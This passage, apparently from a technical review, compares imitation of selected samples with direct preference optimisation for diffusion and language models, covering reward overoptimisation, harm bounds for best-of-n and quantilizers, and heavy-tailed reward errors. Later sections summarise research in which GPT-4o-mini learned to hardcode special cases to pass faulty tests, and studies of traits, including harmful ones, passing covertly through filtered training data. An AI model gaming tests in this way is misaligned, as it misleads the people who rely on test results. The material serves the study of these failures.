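An older comparison, in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023), had the opposite result. The paper introduced DDPO, a policy-gradient method, and compared it with reward-weighted regression, which imitates sampled images and gives more weight to those with higher rewards. DDPO did better on all three rewards tested, which favoured small image files, large image files and aesthetic quality. This is probably because reward-weighted regression uses the denoising loss, which only approximates an image's log-probability, whereas DDPO can use the exact probability of each denoising step. Anil and colleagues point out that the DDPO experiments involved at most 400 prompts. Both results may therefore be right, since policy gradients can work well on a narrow task and become unstable on a broad one.

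DPO needs a substitute for the log-probability as well. Diffusion-DPO (2023) uses the model's error in predicting the noise added to an image. Let e(y) be the squared error of the model in training on image y, and e₀(y) the error of the original model. For a preferred image w and a rejected image l, the usual DPO margin becomes

−β × T × [ (e(w) − e₀(w)) − (e(l) − e₀(l)) ]

where T is the number of denoising steps. Training raises the margin by predicting noise better on the preferred image and worse on the rejected one, relative to the original model.

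In the Diffusion-DPO experiments, SFT on the preferred images alone improved Stable Diffusion 1.5 but made the stronger SDXL model worse. The preferred images came from Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset whose generators were better than Stable Diffusion 1.5 but not better than SDXL. Imitation pulls a model towards the quality of its examples, even when they are worse than what it already produces. A comparison between two mediocre images can still indicate what makes an image better. This is less of a problem for imitation when the examples are selected from the model's own outputs, because the kept images are at least as good as the average.

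Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, show how much the examples matter even for direct optimisation. They paired real photographs with copies in which an image generator had redrawn the most prominent region, usually badly. They first trained the model to make the real photographs more likely relative to its own samples, then applied Diffusion-DPO to the pairs.

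| Training | SD 1.5, PickScore | SD 1.5, HPSv3 | SD 3.5 Medium, PickScore | SD 3.5 Medium, HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.65 | 5.98 | 22.42 | 10.03 |
| Diffusion-DPO, 851,000 labelled pairs | 21.03 | 6.80 | 22.70 | 10.79 |
| Two stages, 512 pairs with real photographs | 21.04 | 7.33 | 22.80 | 12.77 |

With 512 pairs, the method matched or exceeded Diffusion-DPO trained on 851,000. The HPSv3 gains deserve some caution, because the photographs came from the dataset published with that reward model. On SD 1.5, the first stage alone reached an HPSv3 score of 6.83 and the second alone 6.11, so moving the model towards good examples raised the score more than the comparisons did. Chen and colleagues did not test SFT on the same photographs, which would have shown whether the model needed any contrast.

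### One-step and few-step generators

Developers increasingly compress diffusion models into generators that produce an image in one or a few steps. A one-step generator has no denoising path, so DDPO and the path penalty, which depend on that path, do not apply. Two methods from 2026 instead estimate the quantities they need from samples.

*Drifting Preference Optimization for One-Step Generative Models* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026) proposes DrPO, which generates 24 images for each prompt, forms 12 random pairs and uses a reward model to pick the winner of each pair. A fixed network converts the images into features. DrPO moves each image's features towards those of nearby winners and away from those of nearby losers, adds a pull towards samples from the original model, and trains the generator to produce the shifted features. The reward model only has to rank images, so it can be a program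 with no usable gradient.

This update is closely related to imitating winners. If an image outranks a fraction F of the model's outputs, its density among winners is proportional to F and its density among losers is proportional to 1 − F. The implied reward is therefore proportional to log F − log(1 − F), whereas the implied reward for imitating winners is log F. Moving from F = 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.40 to the first expression and 0.10 to the second, so using the losers as well rewards improvement much more when an image is already among the best.

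Jiang and colleagues adapted several direct methods to one-step generation and used PickScore as the reward.

| Training | SDXL-Turbo, PickScore | SD-Turbo, PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.45 | 21.88 |
| GRPO, adapted | 22.50 | 21.98 |
| DPO, adapted | 22.77 | 22.02 |
| DrPO | 23.66 | 23.49 |
| DRaFT | 24.45 | 24.69 |

DRaFT follows the gradient of the reward model through the image. It reached the highest scores, but its images had visible artefacts, and DrPO's images did better when judged by a separate vision-language model. With a large reward model, each DrPO update took 6.17 seconds, compared with 21.62 for DRaFT. When the reward was a non-differentiable program, DrPO raised SD-Turbo's accuracy at drawing the requested number of objects from 33.8% to 42.5%.

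The other method estimates the missing probabilities. *FestDPO* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2026) draws 12 images from the current generator and 12 from the original, and converts them into features. The estimated probability of a preferred or rejected image is the average closeness of the samples to it, measured by a bell-shaped function of a chosen width. These estimates replace the probabilities in the ordinary DPO loss.

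Lee and colleagues prove that their loss converges to DPO's as the number of samples grows and the width shrinks, provided that samples × widthᵈ goes to infinity, where d is the number of features. Even keeping this product constant while halving the width takes 2ᵈ times as many samples, a factor of about 10³⁸ for the 128 features in their protein experiment. The theorem therefore cannot explain why 12 samples are enough for images, where increasing the number to 24 made almost no difference. In a one-dimensional test with thousands of samples, where the theory is more relevant, four kinds of generator all came very close to the tilted distribution.

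SDXL-Turbo fine-tuned with FestDPO scored higher on PickScore than the original model 74%, 68% and 82% of the time on three sets of prompts. With PSO, an earlier preference method for few-step generators, the figures were 66%, 65% and 78%. Human raters also gave FestDPO the highest scores for matching the prompt and for appearance. DrPO did little better than the original model here, but Lee and colleagues had to run it on a fixed set of comparisons, which Jiang and colleagues describe as a naive extension of their method.

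FestDPO was also effective on a one-step generator of protein backbones. Training on 8,000 comparisons that favoured beta sheets, a type of protein structure, raised their share from 15.3% to 29.5%, compared with 21.8% for DrPO. A second set of comparisons favoured backbones for which a real protein sequence is likely to exist. The error on this measure fell from 9.3 to 7.4 ångströms, still far above the 2-ångström threshold for success.

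Neither method's developers compared it with imitation of selected samples, so these gains do not show that direct optimisation is better for one-step generators. Imitation is also less convenient here, because a developer could not simply fine-tune on the best images with the ordinary denoising loss, which Lee and colleagues note makes the outputs of few-step generators blurry. A developer could instead repeat the kind of training that produced the generator, as Feedback GAN does, with selected images as the data.

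## What happens when the measure of preference is wrong

The argument for equivalence assumes that the reward measures what people want. Suppose instead that output D in the toy example is harmful and the reward model mistakenly gives it a reward of 10. Best-of-2 still produces D with probability 0.19, because it uses only the order of the rewards and D already ranked first. The tilted distribution with β = 1 produces D with probability 0.999.

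| Target | Probability of D if its reward is 3 | Probability of D if its reward is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Best-of-64 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Tilted, β = 2 | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 0.43 | 0.999 |

Selection protects against a wrong measure of preference only when few outputs are drawn. Best-of-64 produces D as often as the worst of the tilted distributions does.

### A limit on expected harm

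Let c(y) be the harm that output y causes, which is zero or positive, and let p and q be the base and best-of-n distributions. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely, so

Σ q(y) × c(y) ≤ n × Σ p(y) × c(y)

Best-of-n therefore multiplies expected harm by at most n, however wrong the reward model is. If D causes one unit of harm and the other outputs cause none, best-of-2 raises the expected harm from 0.1 to 0.19, just under the limit of 0.2. This limit holds even if the developer does not know which outputs are harmful. For a filter that keeps a fraction α of all draws, the limit is a factor of 1/α.

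Jessica Taylor's quantilizer relies on the same reasoning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper* (2015), presents it as a safer alternative to a system that maximises its objective, such as one that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the base distribution's outputs by reward and draws at random from the top fraction q, so it multiplies expected harm by at most 1/q. With q = 0.1, this is the same guarantee as for best-of-10, but the noise-free win rate is 0.95 instead of 0.91. If no output may become more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution, no other distribution has a higher average reward.

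Tilting has no such limit when rewards are unbounded. Suppose D has a base probability of one in a million and A is correspondingly more common. Best-of-2 can raise D's probability to at most two in a million. Tilting with β = 1 raises it to 0.8% if D's mistaken reward is 10, and to 99.4% if it is 20. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, tilting can multiply an output's probability by at most exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. With a right-or-wrong verifier, the maximum factor is 1/α, the same as for filtering, so the difference between the two routes matters mainly for graded rewards.

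A limit on the KL divergence is a poor substitute for a limit on how much any one output's probability can rise, because the divergence averages the logarithm of the change in probability over all outputs. Best-of-10 has a divergence of at most 1.40 and can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million output to at most one in 100,000. Another distribution with a divergence of 1.40 can give the same output a probability of 13%. Direct optimisation within that limit will approach this distribution if the output's mistaken reward is high enough.

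### Where the limit stops helping

Choosing the best of n outputs can make any output at most n times as likely, so this guarantee weakens as n grows. If one in 10,000 of the base model's outputs is harmful, best-of-10 keeps the rate at or below one in 1,000, but best-of-1,000 could raise it to one in ten. Repeating the cycle of selection and imitation multiplies these factors, so 20 rounds of best-of-2 could make an output about a million times as likely. Repetition can also amplify a small bias in the reward, as in the experiment on photograph classes.

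The limit is also relative to the base model. If an output has a probability of one in a billion but would cause ten billion units of harm, the base model's expected harm from it is 10 units, and best-of-10 could raise that to 100. A developer can rely on the limit only if the base model's outputs are acceptably safe.

Finally, the guarantee applies to the selected outputs, and a model trained on them may not reproduce their distribution. If the probabilities that the model and the selected distribution give to any set of outputs can differ by up to δ, the model's expected harm can exceed the limit by up to δ times the worst possible harm. Experiments later in this section show that this gap is serious.

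### Overoptimising a flawed reward

Most reward errors are less extreme than giving a harmful output a very high score. A learned reward is roughly right on typical outputs and less reliable on unusual ones. Stronger optimisation can lead the model to unusual outputs that raise the measured reward while true quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimising for an imperfect reward model with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. They used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges because the experiment needed more labels than people could supply. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, optimised for the proxies, and scored the results with the gold standard. The gold reward rose at first, then stalled or fell. The relationship between proxy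 and gold reward was similar for the two methods.

For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward fitted the curve d × (a − b × log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model and a and b are constants. On this curve, the gain falls back to zero when the divergence reaches 7.4 times its value at the peak. Removing the separate reward model does not prevent this decline. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same formula fitted the win rates of DPO and related methods.

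In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues explain why best-of-n fails as n grows. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on base outputs, R the highest possible reward, and C the base model's coverage of an ideal model's outputs. Once n is large enough relative to C, the average true reward of best-of-n falls short of the ideal model's by at most a constant times

R × C × log(R/ε)/n + √n × ε

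The first term shrinks as n grows because more draws are more likely to include a good output. The second term grows because the reward model's errors have more influence on which output is selected. The second term follows from the limit on expected harm, with squared error in place of harm. Selection multiplies the average squared error by at most n, so the average error on selected outputs is at most √n × ε. If ε is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, this limit is 0.1 for n = 4 and 0.5 for n = 100.

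Huang and colleagues prove that some problems cause losses of this size, up to logarithmic factors. Even with the best n, reducing ε by a factor of 1,000 generally improves the guarantee only by a factor of about 100, whereas the best possible method would improve it by the full 1,000. In their experiments on GSM8K's mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while the reward model's score continued to rise.

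One remedy is to accept each output with a probability proportional to how far its reward exceeds a threshold, and to reject everything below the threshold. This gives the optimal distribution when KL is replaced by a chi-squared divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily. Raising a mistaken reward from 10 to 20 then roughly doubles the output's weight if the threshold is low, whereas tilting with β = 1 multiplies it by 22,000. For a fixed chi-squared penalty, the guarantee does not weaken as the number of draws grows. The usual KL penalty can fail to give this guarantee, however strong the penalty is. The chi-squared penalty also works as a training objective, so developers can use it with either route.

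*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* provides the most direct recent comparison. The researchers trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For each one, they found the highest gold reward that could be reached by best-of-n, with up to 8,192 draws, and by tilting. Under both methods, the peak gain grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model and noise-free labels, this relationship explained 99.2% of the variation for best-of-n and 99.1% for tilting. A formula based on log M fit almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

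A simple theory explains the slow growth. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no distribution with divergence K from the base model can exceed the base model's average reward by more than σ√(2K). The number of comparisons sets a second limit, because M comparisons cover at most 2M outputs, and the best of those is unlikely to be more than about σ√(2 log 2M) above average. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises this second limit by only about 37%. The divergence a developer allows should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The experiment only reweighted existing outputs, so it shows that the two targets are similarly vulnerable to reward errors, but not that the two training methods are.

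### When a few errors are enormous

The size of the largest errors also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the measured reward as the true value plus an error. If the measured reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than at any exponential rate, some model can reach any average measured reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base model in KL divergence.

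For example, suppose that, because of errors, the chance that a base output's reward exceeds t is 1/t². Rewards above 10,000 then have a probability of one in 100 million, and they average 20,000. Raising their probability to one in 1,000 adds about 20 to the average reward, but the KL divergence is only about 0.01. The other 99.9% of outputs are almost unchanged, so the true value need not improve at all. Best-of-n would need at least 100,000 draws to raise the probability as much.

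Selection can also fail when the threshold is high. Kwa and colleagues consider a filter that keeps only outputs above a reward threshold. If the reward's error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the kept outputs returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises, because an extreme reward almost always comes from an extreme error. If the error is instead independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, both strict thresholds and weak KL penalties can raise the average true value without limit, under slightly different technical conditions.

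Two open reward models appeared to be light-tailed in tests. Rewards on 16,000 texts generated by a Llama model roughly followed a normal curve, and a deliberate search for high-scoring token sequences found none with a reward extreme enough to exploit without a large divergence. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have required a divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by only 0.03. This is reassuring for those two models, but the independence assumption probably fails in practice, and future reward models may have heavier tails. A developer can prevent this particular failure by limiting the reward to a fixed range.

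### Learning to cheat from honest answers

Even a filter that judges every output correctly may not control what a model learns. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on programming problems that came with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass all the tests only by cheating, which here means including a special case for the wrong test.

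1. They instructed the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases. It cheated in 28% of its answers.
2. They sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and used a language model to filter out any remaining cheating. They also inspected the data by hand and removed two or three more cases.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the remaining 146 answers. One version kept the instruction to cheat in the training prompts, and another left it out.
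4. They tested both versions on new problems of the same kind.

The model trained with the instruction left in cheated less than before, while the model trained without it cheated significantly more. The second model's training examples all ended in honest programs, so it would not have cheated at all if it had reproduced them exactly.

The reasoning that preceded the programs probably explains this result. Half of the kept answers mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% identified a test as wrong. SFT makes all of this text more likely, not only the final program. Filtering on the program alone does not change the distribution of reasoning that leads to each program. When the training prompt omitted the instruction to cheat, the model learned to think about passing the tests without being told to, and this seems to have outweighed the effect of the honest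 programs that followed.

Training on the same 146 answers also increased cheating in GPT-4o, but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. In every model, leaving out the instruction produced more cheating than keeping it, so the effect does not depend entirely on training the same model that the answers were sampled from.

Azarbal and colleagues also report that training on the honest examples without the instruction produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on examples that all cheated. One reader objected that this comparison is misleading, because the ordinary training kept the instruction and so may have taught the model to cheat only when told to. Other readers asked for a version trained on the programs alone, which would show whether the reasoning is responsible, but the researchers have not reported one. The dataset is small and covers one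 kind of task, although a multiple-choice version gave the same result. The researchers do not think this mechanism explains why leading models cheat today.

Azarbal and colleagues tested only SFT, so whether reinforcement learning would avoid the problem is unknown. A policy gradient that rewards an honest program also reinforces the reasoning before it. But it can also penalise reasoning that ends in cheating, which the filtered dataset only omits. Reinforcement learning also normally uses the same prompt for sampling and training. A fair test would apply both methods to the same problems with the same change of prompt.

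### Traits that pass through filtered data

A careful reader could have noticed the suspicious reasoning in the programming experiment. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported a stranger effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it generate unrelated data, such as number sequences. They then filtered out any reference to the trait and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest, and the student often acquired the trait anyway. They reported similar results with code and written reasoning, and for harmful behaviour as well as harmless preferences.

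van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with open models. Each student learned from 10,000 filtered sequences, and a control student learned from sequences by a teacher without the trait. In one case, a Qwen student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. A simple classifier could hardly tell one trait's sequences from the control sequences. It scored 0.53 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

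The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, and Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on data from teachers that preferred those animals. The effect was also weaker when the data consisted of chess moves. Other tests have shown that traits can transfer through more kinds of data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transfer in all eight new tasks it tested. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used faithful paraphrases, and a preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the preference and by 18.1 when the text contradicted it.

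Cloud and colleagues concluded that teacher and student must share a base model for traits to transfer. Later work supports this for strong transfer through numbers, although Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found weak transfer between different base models. Traits pass between models more easily when the teacher answers ordinary questions instead, probably because faint traces of the preference remain after filtering.

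Transfer also depends on the training method. Many of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original network and trains a small addition to it. The addition's rank limits how many directions it can change the network in. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained the whole network. They also found that transfer depended on using the same background instructions in training and testing. One student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training on data from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the instructions matched and 12.9% when the test omitted them.

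Feng and colleagues corrected part of this account by choosing the best learning rate for each rank separately, and found that transfer fell steadily as rank increased. With 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. But full training also transferred the trait with much more data. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that LoRA is also unnecessary when researchers create the teacher by altering its internal activity instead of its instructions. LoRA clearly makes the effect easier to produce, but calling the effect an artefact of LoRA is too strong.

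Training a model to imitate selected outputs usually meets the shared-base condition, because the sampled model and the trained model start out the same. But if the two are still identical when training begins, the sampler has no extra trait to pass on. The risk arises when the sampler has special instructions or additional training, as with the expert models that some developers merge by training one model on their filtered outputs.

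### Whether direct optimisation blocks hidden traits

Direct optimisation does not remove the problem, because a judge's preferences can pass a trait to the trained model even when the judge writes none of the training data. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested both routes with the same kind of biased judge. A neutral Qwen model wrote five number sequences for each prompt. The judge, another copy of the model, picked the sequences that an instruction to love a certain animal made most and least likely. SFT imitated only the most likely sequence, while DPO used both. The researchers also trained models with the choices reversed. The table gives the difference in preference for the animal between models trained on the normal choices and those trained on the reversed ones.

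| Training | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, one round | 1.22 | 2.26 | 1.35 |
| SFT, two rounds | 1.92 | 3.72 | 1.92 |
| DPO, one round | 13.34 | 13.24 | 1.36 |
| DPO, two rounds | 8.24 | 9.58 | 0.18 |

After one round, DPO transferred the preference for cats and lions much more strongly than SFT did. But DPO had up to 30,000 examples and SFT had at most 10,000, so DPO's use of rejected sequences may not fully explain the difference. A second round strengthened the effect under SFT and weakened it under DPO. When the judge compared sequences by giving a written answer, as judge models usually do, transfer was weaker and often went in the wrong direction.

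Existing preference data can also carry a trait. Logit-linear selection keeps the pairs for which a hidden instruction most increases a teacher's preference for the chosen response. The responses appear unrelated to the instruction, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that DPO on these pairs strengthens the trait more than DPO on a random subset. The effect can occur even when the student and teacher have different base models.

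Reinforcement learning with fresh samples seems to transfer traits more weakly than SFT, though nobody has compared the two under matched conditions. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used GRPO to train two small models that wrote only invented words or numbers. The reward came from a judge, a copy of the student's base model that preferred a particular animal. Of 48 combinations of model, judge, kind of text and pair of animals, two failed a validity check and 17 showed transfer at a 5% false-discovery rate. In a typical case, the relative likelihood of the two animals' names differed by only about 7% between students trained with different judges, and the animals the students named rarely changed.

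In two combinations, Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges, and the transfer disappeared. They detected no transfer when the judge had a different base model. In 12 further combinations, they tested judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, the student's preference had moved measurably towards the judge's in four of these combinations and away from it in two.

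Keeping a student close to its base model does not prevent it from learning a hidden trait from preference data. When Feng and colleagues trained students with DPO on pairs chosen by logit-linear selection, a larger β, which means a stronger KL penalty, made the transfer stronger, and they observed none with a small β. A developer who strengthens the KL penalty to limit overoptimisation may therefore make hidden traits easier to transfer.
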